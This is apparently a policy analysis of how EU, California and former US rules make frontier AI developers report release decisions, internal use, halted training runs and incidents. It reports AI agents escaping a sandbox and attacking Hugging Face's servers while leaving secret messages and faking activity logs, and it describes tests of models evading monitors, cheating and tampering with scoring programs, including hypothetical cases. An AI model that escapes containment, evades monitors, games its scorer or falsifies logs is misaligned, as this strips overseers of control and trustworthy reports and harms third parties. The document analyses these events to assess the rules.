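First, the company must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including what safety margin it has allowed. The margin accounts for the possibility that tests miss some of what a model can do, that the model improves after the tests, or that safeguards fail. Suppose a company has decided not to release any model that can solve more than 40% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and its new model solves 30%. It would have to explain why a margin of ten percentage points is enough, given that a determined user with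 better tools might get more out of the model than the company's testers did.

The company must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. If the justification depends on a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking, for example, one such condition is that somebody finds a reliable way around the filter. Stating these conditions in advance makes it harder for the company to explain a problem like this away later.

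The company must also describe how it decided to proceed with developing, releasing or using the model, and whether governments, outside evaluators or others influenced the decision. Because this requirement covers development, the report on a released model could reveal that the company had paused training and later resumed it. But the measure doesn't require a list of interruptions, so a company could describe its decision to continue without mentioning an earlier decision to stop.

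The rest of the Model Report helps officials test the argument. A signatory must provide all the test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials who doubt a score can ask for more samples. The signatory must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers have drawn out the model's capabilities as fully as they can. It must attach any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why it used none.

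The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm. This differs from most published system cards. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* observes that companies have typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk. The Code accepts qualitative estimates, however, so a company may write "moderate" where an official would prefer a number.

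*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined the public frameworks, model cards and similar documents of more than a dozen companies. It looked for passages relevant to each measure under the 16 safety and security commitments in the third draft of the Code, and for most measures it found them from at least five companies. This suggests that the drafters built largely on existing practice, and it weakens the complaint that the Code's demands are foreign to the industry. But a vague promise can count as a relevant passage, just like a detailed account, so the study doesn't measure how complete the companies' reports were. It also doesn't measure how soon after release the reports appeared, and it preceded both the final Code and SB 53.

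A company might argue that a risk is acceptable because its rivals have already released models that are just as dangerous. Frameworks allow this argument in what the AI Office calls marginal-risk clauses, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has such an exception. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories at a meeting on 17 July 2026 that companies may rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, and must then meet strict requirements on evidence and procedure. This limit matters for Measure 7.2 because rivals' releases could otherwise become the standard reason for proceeding.

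### When the AI Office gets the report, and what the public sees

The deadlines in Measures 7.6 and 7.7 depend on what has happened to the model.

| Event | What the signatory owes the AI Office | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The model goes on the market | The full Model Report, redacted only where national security law requires it | By the time of release |
| The signatory needs longer, and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith | An interim report with the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the risk landscape | Interim report without delay; full report up to 15 business days late |
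| Something materially undermines the justification, such as a serious incident or a near miss | An updated report, with a log of what changed and why | Completed within a reasonable time, then sent within five business days of internal approval |
| The signatory deliberately changes the model and releases the change, and the change requires an update | An updated report based on a new full risk assessment | Completed before it releases the change |
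| The model is still among the signatory's most capable on the market | An updated report | At least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or it is at least as safe as an approved reference model |

A signatory that is late can postpone the descriptions of the model and the detailed test results for three weeks, but its reasons for proceeding are among the few things it can't postpone. The drafters apparently thought officials need the argument for a release sooner than the complete evidence behind it.

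The public gets much less. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective. It doesn't have to publish a summary if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model that has been through the full process. AI Frontiers says companies "must" publish, but leaves out these conditions.

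The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to give the reasons for proceeding. European readers may therefore get roughly the same information as Californians, while only the AI Office sees the argument connecting the results and safeguards to the decision.

There are sensible grounds for confidentiality, since a full justification may tell an attacker which safeguard the company relies on most. But the arrangement leaves the checking almost entirely to the AI Office, so it depends on how many capable people the Office has. The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff, and they worried that its existing employees had to spend their time on urgent deadlines. For the first year, a company that sent a weak justification did not risk a fine. The Office acquired stronger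 powers on 2 August 2026, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that it can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines.

### Who signed the chapter

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. That total is a poor measure of how many companies the Safety and Security chapter covers, because the chapter concerns only providers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

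xAI, which signed only this chapter, accused the Code of "overreach", TechInformed reported. Meta's objection, as Euronews (2025) summarized it, was that the Code restricts innovation. TechInformed also noticed that no Chinese company was on the first list, and there was still none on the list of September 2026.

A company that does not sign the Code must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers it a strong incentive to sign that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that companies that decline to sign do not get the legal certainty that signatories do.

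OpenAI and xAI, which signed the EU's code of practice, have promised to send the AI Office their reasons for releasing a model without waiting for a request. Meta did not sign and has made no such promise. It might submit something similar anyway, because it has to persuade the Office that it has assessed and reduced its models' systemic risks. But Meta can choose the form of that submission, and it hasn't agreed to list the conditions under which its argument would fail. If the Office finds the submission insufficient, the Office has to ask for more.

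### OpenAI's case for releasing Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how much of its reasoning a company can make public through voluntary documents and a system card. The release was hard to justify because OpenAI had designated the model as Critical for cybersecurity two days earlier.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, outlines the argument for releasing Astra. Astra met the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had "accordingly" strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model. The case for release therefore rests on the safeguards rather than on a claim that the capability was harmless or that the tests had exaggerated it.

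The safeguards for Astra included stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its checkpoints, and monitoring of its tool use, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI said its additional safety work addressed the risks of malicious users abusing the model and of the model taking unauthorized actions by itself. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model in stages, beginning with a limited set of organizations in a program called Daybreak Access.

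Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has the same date as the first stage of the release and so met California's deadline. About 50 of its first 70 pages concern alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and monitorability (whether people can detect when it doesn't). OpenAI tested whether Astra would respect warnings and automatic reviews of its actions, whether it would exploit a planted opportunity to cheat while working on difficult hacking problems, and whether it could evade monitors. OpenAI also ran simulations based on its staff's traffic with Codex, its programming agent, to predict problems in real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran outside evaluations.

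The card's section on internal deployment is less than a page long, which is surprisingly short for a company whose agents had attacked another firm's servers during testing two months earlier. A report that the law requires when a model is released will naturally focus on customers, even when much of the danger arises before they can use the model.

Outsiders can check some of this. Anyone with an account can see which cyber requests Astra refuses and try known methods of getting around the refusals. Researchers can rerun HealthBench, a published test of medical answers that OpenAI used for the card. They can't rerun a simulation based on OpenAI's private traffic or confirm that the company encrypts its checkpoints. They also need access to the model without its safeguards to test whether Astra is at the Critical level and whether the safeguards make enough difference.

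On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra departed from safety rules in tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên that drew on AFP.

OpenAI's case rests on the safeguards, not on a claim that the model always behaves well, so this finding doesn't refute it but does make the quality of those safeguards more important. Under the Code, a company in this position would have to explain to the AI Office why its safety margin was still large enough if the safeguards sometimes failed. As a signatory, OpenAI had to give the Office a Model Report on Astra by the time it placed the model on the EU market, so officials should have a fuller argument than the public does.

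OpenAI has also revised the card since the release, adding an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra (OpenAI, 2026, web version change log). It isn't clear that California required this, since dots use an existing model and SB 53's duty begins again only with a new or substantially modified one. The Code is clearer, because its examples of changes that may call for an updated Model Report include a material change in how a company integrates a model into AI systems.

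### How the next card presented the evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its structure is more helpful than that of the September card, where the assessment under the *Preparedness Framework* began on page 71, after long sections on behavior, health and hallucinations. In the November card, the assessment comes almost at the beginning, after short sections on training data and internal deployment. For biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, OpenAI separates the tests it used to judge whether a model had reached a threshold from "additional informational assessments". The card then describes the threats and the safeguards against them.

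This separation helps readers who want to know why a company released a model. When a card presents 60 test results together, nobody outside the company can tell which ones would have stopped the release if they had come out differently. Listing the tests that informed each threshold judgment narrows the possibilities, so critics can focus on whether those tests were hard enough.

The cards remain hard to read as explanations. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the November card and remarked that a lot of the material needs to be there in case something goes wrong but looks exactly as one would expect, and he tried to skip it. He reads these documents regularly, and a legislator or journalist reading one for the first time would have more trouble finding the few pages that bear on the decision. SB 53 doesn't make this easier, because it lets developers put the required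 summaries wherever they choose. A short statement at the front of the card could give the decision, the main reasons for it and what would change the company's mind. This would add little work for a signatory that already has to write those things down for the AI Office.

### Why a cancelled model has no report

Between these two cards, OpenAI withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from public release. SB 53 did not require a transparency report on it, because a developer owes that report only when it deploys a model. The Code's Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market. If a company finishes its risk assessment and concludes that a model is too dangerous to sell, neither reporting rule requires it to send that conclusion to anyone.

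If a delayed model is eventually released, the company has to publish its test results. It may also explain why the model was late, but SB 53 doesn't require it to mention the delay. Axios reported that OpenAI had slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model might reach the Critical level. OpenAI referred to that earlier assessment in its 1 September post.

The release trigger also distorts what officials and the public can learn from the reports they get. Imagine two companies that each assess ten models. The first is strict and rejects two, while the second approves all ten. The AI Office receives eight reports from the first and ten from the second, all concluding that the risks are acceptable. It can't tell from these reports which company has the stricter standard, or whether either company's tests have ever stopped a release. Medical researchers have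 a similar problem when drug companies publish only their successful trials. Reports on the rejected models would be especially informative, because they would show what level of risk a company refuses to accept in practice.

Signs of a cancelled model can still reach the AI Office indirectly. A signatory must update its report on a model already on the market if a near miss involving "a similar model" materially undermines the case for it. An unreleased successor could count as similar, so if it nearly caused a serious incident during testing, the company might have to revise its report on the version customers use. Every Model Report must also describe, in general terms, how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months. An official could notice that a planned improvement never arrived. Under the Code, however, the Office will treat such plans as subject to change,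 so the company doesn't have to explain why it dropped one.

The six-month updates offer another clue, though an unintended one. A signatory can skip an update if it is going to release a more capable model in less than a month. If it relies on that exception and then cancels the new model, it has to send the update after all. That update would give the Office reason to suspect that the plans had changed, but it would concern the old model and need not explain what was wrong with the new one.

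The Code covers withdrawals better than cancellations. If a company takes a model off the market because its safeguards have failed, the original justification almost certainly no longer holds, and the company must send the AI Office an update explaining what changed. It must also keep detailed documentation of the model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after placing it on the market, a period that never begins if the model doesn't go on the market.

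## Reporting duties that apply before a model is released

If a developer cancels a model, California does not require a transparency report and the EU does not require a Model Report, but the developer may already have given officials some information about it. Large developers must report to California on the risks of using their models internally, and a company planning a very large training run for the European market must notify the European Commission. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order also required companies to report their training plans.

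### California's summaries of internal use

Section 22757.12(d), in the text AGORA reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to send OES a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" of its models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to OES in writing.

Developers can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Pistillo's memorandum for Apollo Research, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. On a quarterly schedule, OES would receive about two summaries in six months.

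The information OES receives depends on the company's own assessments. The statute doesn't specify what a summary must contain or how often a company must assess its internal use. A company has to summarize every assessment it made in a quarter, so a company that made none apparently has nothing to send. It would then have to reconcile the lack of assessments with its safety framework, which must describe how it assesses these risks.

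The wording does not clearly cover a model that a company withholds from its own staff. Suppose testers find that a new model keeps disabling its monitoring, and managers decide that nobody else may use it. One could argue that the company must still send OES a summary, because the testers assessed the risk that internal use would create, or that no risk is "resulting from internal use" if there is no such use. The first reading better fits a duty meant to alert the state to danger inside companies, but it is an inference. Even under that reading, the company has to summarize only the assessment. It could report an elevated risk that the model evades oversight and say that it has "applied mitigations", without disclosing that the mitigation was to withhold the model from staff.

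It is also unclear whether training counts as internal use. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as arising from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which suggests that development and use are different. This would mean, though it is again an inference, that the summaries don't have to cover a danger that appears only during reinforcement learning. An actual accident might still fall under the separate duty to report incidents. A lawyer for the state could reply that a model in reinforcement learning is already carrying out tasks on the company's computers. The statute's example of an internal-use risk, a model circumventing oversight mechanisms, can happen at that stage.

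Because the summaries are quarterly, a company that stops a run the day after filing one may not have to report again for three months. The subdivision mentions "written updates, as appropriate", but it lets the company decide when an update is appropriate.

SB 53 requires OES to review the critical safety incident reports that companies send, but doesn't require it to review their internal-use summaries. The law also lets OES and the Attorney General forward incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but it doesn't mention forwarding the summaries. OES must restrict the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". If an analyst inferred from a summary that a company had withdrawn a dangerous model from its engineers, the analyst might therefore have no clear authority to warn a federal agency. The summaries are exempt from public-records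 requests, which protects companies from publicity and may make them more candid, but that candor is less useful if nobody has to read the summaries or can act on them.

The reporting duties in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027, so a company that halts a training run before then does not have to report the model to either state. Both states will also require developers to register. Officials will then know which companies train models of this size, including those that have released nothing, but developers will not have to register individual training runs.

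### Notifying the European Commission

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after a model reaches the training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP or "it becomes known that it will be met" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The version of the Act consolidated on 27 July 2026 has the same deadline, so the summer's amendments did not remove it (European Commission, *Article 52*).

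The phrase about the future matters for unreleased models. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the legislators' explanation that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance, so a developer can work out before training ends, and usually before it begins, that a model will cross the threshold.

A notification must show that the model meets the compute threshold. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that this includes the estimated compute and the method used to calculate it. The provider may also argue that its model, despite its size, is not as capable as the most advanced models and should be exempt from the stricter duties. If the Commission rejects this argument, those duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the European Commission's FAQ. If a provider does not notify the Commission and the Commission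 finds out about the model, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk.

Article 52 gives officials early notice that a large model exists, which is a fairly objective fact, but it does not require companies to tell them when training stops. The Commission could receive a notification in March, hear nothing more, and not know in December whether the company had finished, delayed or abandoned the model.

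Companies that signed the Code of Practice have also promised to test during development. Pistillo quotes Measure 1.2, which commits them to assessing systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle". Each signatory sends the AI Office a framework that shows roughly when it should be testing, for instance after every 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training. The office doesn't automatically receive the results at the time. They would normally appear in the Model Report, but that report may never be due if a bad result leads the company to stop development for good.

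Officials must request any further information. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider for its technical documentation and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. According to the FAQ, the documentation covers the training process, tests, computing resources and energy consumption, among other things, and providers must keep it up to date throughout the model's lifecycle.

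This is the strongest tool in any of the regimes for finding out why a run stopped, because the Commission can ask directly. But an official needs a reason to ask, and a notification can provide one. If a company reported that it planned to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and its documentation months later shows 0.8 × 10^26, the official has an obvious reason to ask about the gap.

### Whether the AI Act applies during training

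A company might refuse to answer such a question on the ground that the AI Act doesn't apply yet. Under Article 2(8), as Apollo Research quotes it, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service. Recital 25, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, explicitly extends this to product-oriented research, testing and development, and pretraining a commercial model is clearly product-oriented. Read literally, Article 2(8) would remove every duty under the Act until release.

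The literal reading makes part of Article 52 pointless. A provider about to release a model has finished training it, so it already knows whether the model crossed the threshold. Article 52 starts a two-week deadline when a provider learns that a model *will* cross the threshold, which makes sense only if the legislators expected notifications during training or earlier. A specific rule like this would normally prevail over a general exemption.

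The Commission also considers that its supervision starts early. Under its guidelines on general-purpose models, as quoted by PPC Land, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* concludes that duties covering the whole lifecycle, such as keeping documentation, apply from that point. Recital 97, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but it excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market.

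One way to reconcile these provisions is to read the duties as covering a model's whole development, but only if the model is headed for release. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model *and* places it on the market, and the FAQ describes the notification duty as concerning models "to be placed on the EU market". On this reading, a company that halts a run and resumes it would have to show that it managed the risks properly throughout. If it abandons the model instead, it could say that it never became the model's provider, which would make it harder for outsiders to learn about cancelled models. On the day of the halt, nobody can be sure which case applies, since the company may not have decided whether to resume.

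This reconciliation is an inference, and so is the view that Article 52 prevails over Article 2(8). The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, as the FAQ acknowledges, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Code doesn't remove the doubt. Its signatories promise to manage risks during development, but the promise is a way of demonstrating compliance with the Act, so the Commission would find it hard to enforce if the Act doesn't apply to an abandoned model.

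Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. He suggests that Article 2(8) exempts research and testing up to the point of internal use, after which the Act applies unless the company developed and uses the system solely for scientific research. He relies on the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". If a developer in San Francisco stopped a training run and gave the latest checkpoint to its engineers in Dublin, it might bring the system built on that checkpoint under the Act. Apollo Research adds that the Act might also apply if the system stayed in California and only its output reached the staff in Dublin.

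The Commission's FAQ is more cautious and treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the internal process is essential to a product or service offered to others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. A model that writes half the code for a European chatbot might qualify. The company would argue that the model was convenient but not essential, because its engineers could have written the code themselves. That argument gets weaker as companies use their models for more of their work.

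### A run halted at 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP

California and the EU would treat the following case differently. Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. It plans a 90-day pretraining run that will use 3 × 10^26 FLOP at a steady rate, and it intends to sell the model in Europe. It reserves the computers 30 days before the run starts. On day 24 of the run, it stops training because a test shows that the model can evade its monitors.

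| Day | Training compute so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the start | 0 | The company commits the computers and so knows that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP |
| 16 days before the start | 0 | Article 52 notification is due, if the two weeks run from that knowledge |
| Day 3 | 10^25 | The model crosses the EU threshold |
| Day 17 | About 5.7 × 10^25 | Notification is due even if the two weeks run only from the crossing |
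| Day 24 | 8 × 10^25 | The company halts the run |
| Day 30 | 10^26 | The model would have crossed the threshold in SB 53 |
| Day 90 | 3 × 10^26 | The run would have ended |

The Commission should therefore have known about the model for at least a week when the run stopped, or for 40 days if the company had to notify as soon as it committed the computers. This follows from the numbers and the wording of Article 52, provided Article 2(8) doesn't remove the duty to notify. But the company doesn't have to notify the Commission again when it stops, and the AI Office would learn why it stopped only if officials asked or the company volunteered the reason.

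Under SB 53, the company probably became a frontier developer when it started the run, because it planned to use more than 10^26 FLOP, and its revenue makes it a large one. Whether it remains a frontier developer may depend on whether it postpones or cancels the rest of the run. If it postpones the remaining 66 days of training, it still "intends to use" the full amount. If it cancels, it has used 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP and no longer intends to use more, so it could argue that the definition no longer covers it. This is an inference from the present tense of "intends". A court could instead look at what the company intended when training began, which would keep it within the definition.

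The unfinished model is arguably not a frontier model, because its training compute is 20% short of 10^26 FLOP. If so, the internal-use summaries don't have to cover it, even if 2,000 employees use the last checkpoint every day, though this is again an inference. If the company later gave the checkpoint 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and it would clearly be a frontier model.

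One would want a worried company to stop training early, but doing so also keeps the model below the compute threshold for California's oversight. An evasive model is no safer on day 24 of training than on day 31. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which companies to regulate, but a poor way to decide which halted runs matter.

### A halted reinforcement learning run

Suppose the company has finished pretraining a base model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It plans to use another 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP for reinforcement learning but stops after 0.2 × 10^26, when the model begins to tamper with the program that scores its work. The total is 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

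California's definitions clearly apply here, because the base model was a frontier model before reinforcement learning started and the company is a frontier developer whether or not it resumes training. Its framework has to cover the model. If its staff use either the base model or the later checkpoint, the company's next summary to OES should include an assessment of the resulting catastrophic risk. The halt itself still doesn't trigger a report. If nobody uses the model outside training, the company can also argue that development isn't use, and OES might not be told about the tampering.

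In the EU, the additional training does not require a new notification under Article 52. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that anything the original provider does to a model after the large pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle. Only other companies that modify the model can cross a threshold for creating a new one. So the company would have notified the Commission only once, when it planned or pretrained the base model.

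The same principle, however, weakens the company's defense under Article 2(8) if the base model is already on the European market. This is true of many reinforcement learning runs, since developers often improve a model that customers are using. If the improved version is legally the same model, it is hard to argue that the work takes place before the model goes on the market. The duty to assess and reduce risks would then apply during the run, and the Commission could ask for documents about it without first having to show that the run is within the law's scope. The Commission's FAQ doesn't apply its guidelines to this point, so this too is an inference, but it follows quite directly from treating the versions as one model. If the company had never released the base model, the dispute over Article 2(8) would be the same as for pretraining.

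Reinforcement learning is the stage at which a model acts, so a halt there is more likely to result from something the model did. The rules cover this example better than the first one because of the compute already used in pretraining, not because of the model's behavior.

### The American scheme that covered training

The United States once had a reporting scheme that covered model training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by deceiving the people who control them.

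The companies had to report ongoing and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights from attack, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behavior. Until the department set its own threshold, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

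The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. It then proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Under the proposal, a company would have to notify BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 FLOP or planned one within the next six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer BIS's questions and seven more days to answer any request for clarification. After a quarter with such activity, it would have to report for each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report.

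BIS might have noticed the halted run in the example, depending on whether the company still planned to complete it. Suppose the rule had been in force and the run had started on 1 February. The company's 15 January notice would have listed the run as planned. By the next notice, on 15 April, the run had been stopped for about seven weeks. If the company had abandoned it and had no other large runs, it would have sent an "affirmation of no applicable activities", and an official could have compared the two messages and seen that the planned run was missing. If the company still hoped to complete the run by 15 October, it would have listed it as planned again, and the notice would not have revealed the halt.

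The notice had no field for reasons. BIS could have asked for them, since its list of topics was open-ended and included "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models. But under the proposed text, BIS would send questions only after a company gave notice of activity. To question a company that reported no activity, BIS would have had to use some other power, such as a subpoena. The required red-team results concerned a "developed" model, and a company could have said that an abandoned checkpoint did not qualify. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that companies would report "additions, updates, or changes" to earlier information, and the cancellation of a planned run looks very much like a change. The draft regulation itself was less clear on this.

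The reinforcement learning example would probably have gone unreported. BIS counted reinforcement learning as training but applied its threshold to each "training run", so a run of 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP on a finished base model fell below it unless officials treated all of a model's training as one run. California and the EU avoid this problem by adding together the compute used in different stages.

The reports on computing clusters offered a partial check on companies' declarations of large training runs. A cluster at the proposed threshold of 10^20 operations per second could in theory perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP in about 35 days. Real training uses only part of a cluster's capacity, and at 40% the run would take about 87 days. If a company owned such a cluster and declared no large runs for half a year, that would have called for an explanation, although the company might have been using the machines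 to serve customers.

BIS wanted the information for national defense, because the order's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, lets the President study whether American industry can supply what defense needs. One stated purpose of the reports was to determine whether the government should stimulate the development of these models. Officials considering that question might have treated a halted training run as a supply problem and asked how soon it could restart. They were also interested in dangerous capabilities. In either case, the public would have learned little, because the Act prohibited publishing the companies' answers unless the President found that withholding them was contrary to the national defense.

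The burden on companies was small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as a proposal that the government did not finalize. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. His administration called the Biden requirements "unnecessarily burdensome", according to PPC Land (2026). Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary review of models shortly before release, so companies can stop a training run without telling the federal government that it had begun.

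## Incident reports and disclosures by employees

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the government even when the model involved has never been released, but it defines these incidents narrowly. The first big test of this requirement, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, led to no compulsory report.

### California's four kinds of incident

The enacted text, as AGORA reproduces it, counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

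- Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorization, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

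A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and meet the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, which doesn't include a fall in the value of a company's shares. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

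These definitions leave large gaps. Suppose a model carries out a cyberattack by itself that costs businesses $900 million but injures nobody. The damage is too small to count as a catastrophe, and the rules on stolen weights and loss of control don't apply without an injury. The developer would have to report the attack only if the model had also deceived the developer. However, the developer would have to report a loss of control that broke one person's arm.

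Legislators narrowed the list of reportable incidents late in the bill's passage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. San Francisco Public Press traced one change to 5 September 2025. The July draft covered thefts of model weights that could lead to safety risks, but the September version required an injury or a death. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards. Any injury might come months after the theft, when a warning would be much less useful.

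### What a developer reports, and when

A developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have occurred. A developer that expects its model to hurt someone soon therefore has no duty to warn under this rule unless the model has already done harm or has deceived the developer.

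Under SB 53, an incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have submitted one about the attack on its servers. OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

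The reports stay confidential. From 2027, OES will produce an anonymized annual summary, but it will cover only incidents the agency has reviewed, so it could omit an event that the agency considers outside the definition. San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies that met the thresholds in 2025. With so few, a detailed description of an incident would probably identify the developer, so OES may have to keep its descriptions vague.

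### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability, apparently to find the test's answers. The attack involved a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more capable unreleased one, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

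Politico reported that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at OES, told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He added that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed recent incidents voluntarily. OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

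This conclusion is fairly secure for three of the four categories. The rules on weights and loss of control both require a death or injury, and no one has reported either. OpenAI's witness at the hearing declined to say whether the attack was a loss of control, since the term has both technical and legal meanings, but the answer doesn't affect the duty to report unless someone was killed or injured.

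The rule on catastrophic risk is slightly harder to apply. The agents' conduct fits the definition well because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the known damage was far below $1 billion, and the more natural reading of the statute is that a catastrophic risk materializes when the catastrophe happens. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper by legislative staff for the hearing, follows this reading and describes the reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. One could instead argue that the statute requires only "harm" from a risk that materializes, so a small loss would be enough if a much larger one had been foreseeable.

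That summary leaves out deception, the only category that doesn't require harm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, also focused on the casualty and damage thresholds when she told the hearing that the law left "gaping holes". Snow did not mention a separate analysis of deception when he answered her.

### The case for calling the attack deception

The deception category has several elements, and each needs some evidence from the attack.

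An incident qualifies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer. According to Mission Local's account of METR's investigation, the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The secret messages might be concealment without deception, but faking a log is clearly deceptive, and the developer relies on logs to see what its models have done.

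The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents falsified the logs to get a better score, not to subvert monitoring. Courts have no settled way to determine a model's purpose. If a judge looked at the effect instead, the false logs might meet the requirement, because they make monitoring less reliable whatever the agents intended.

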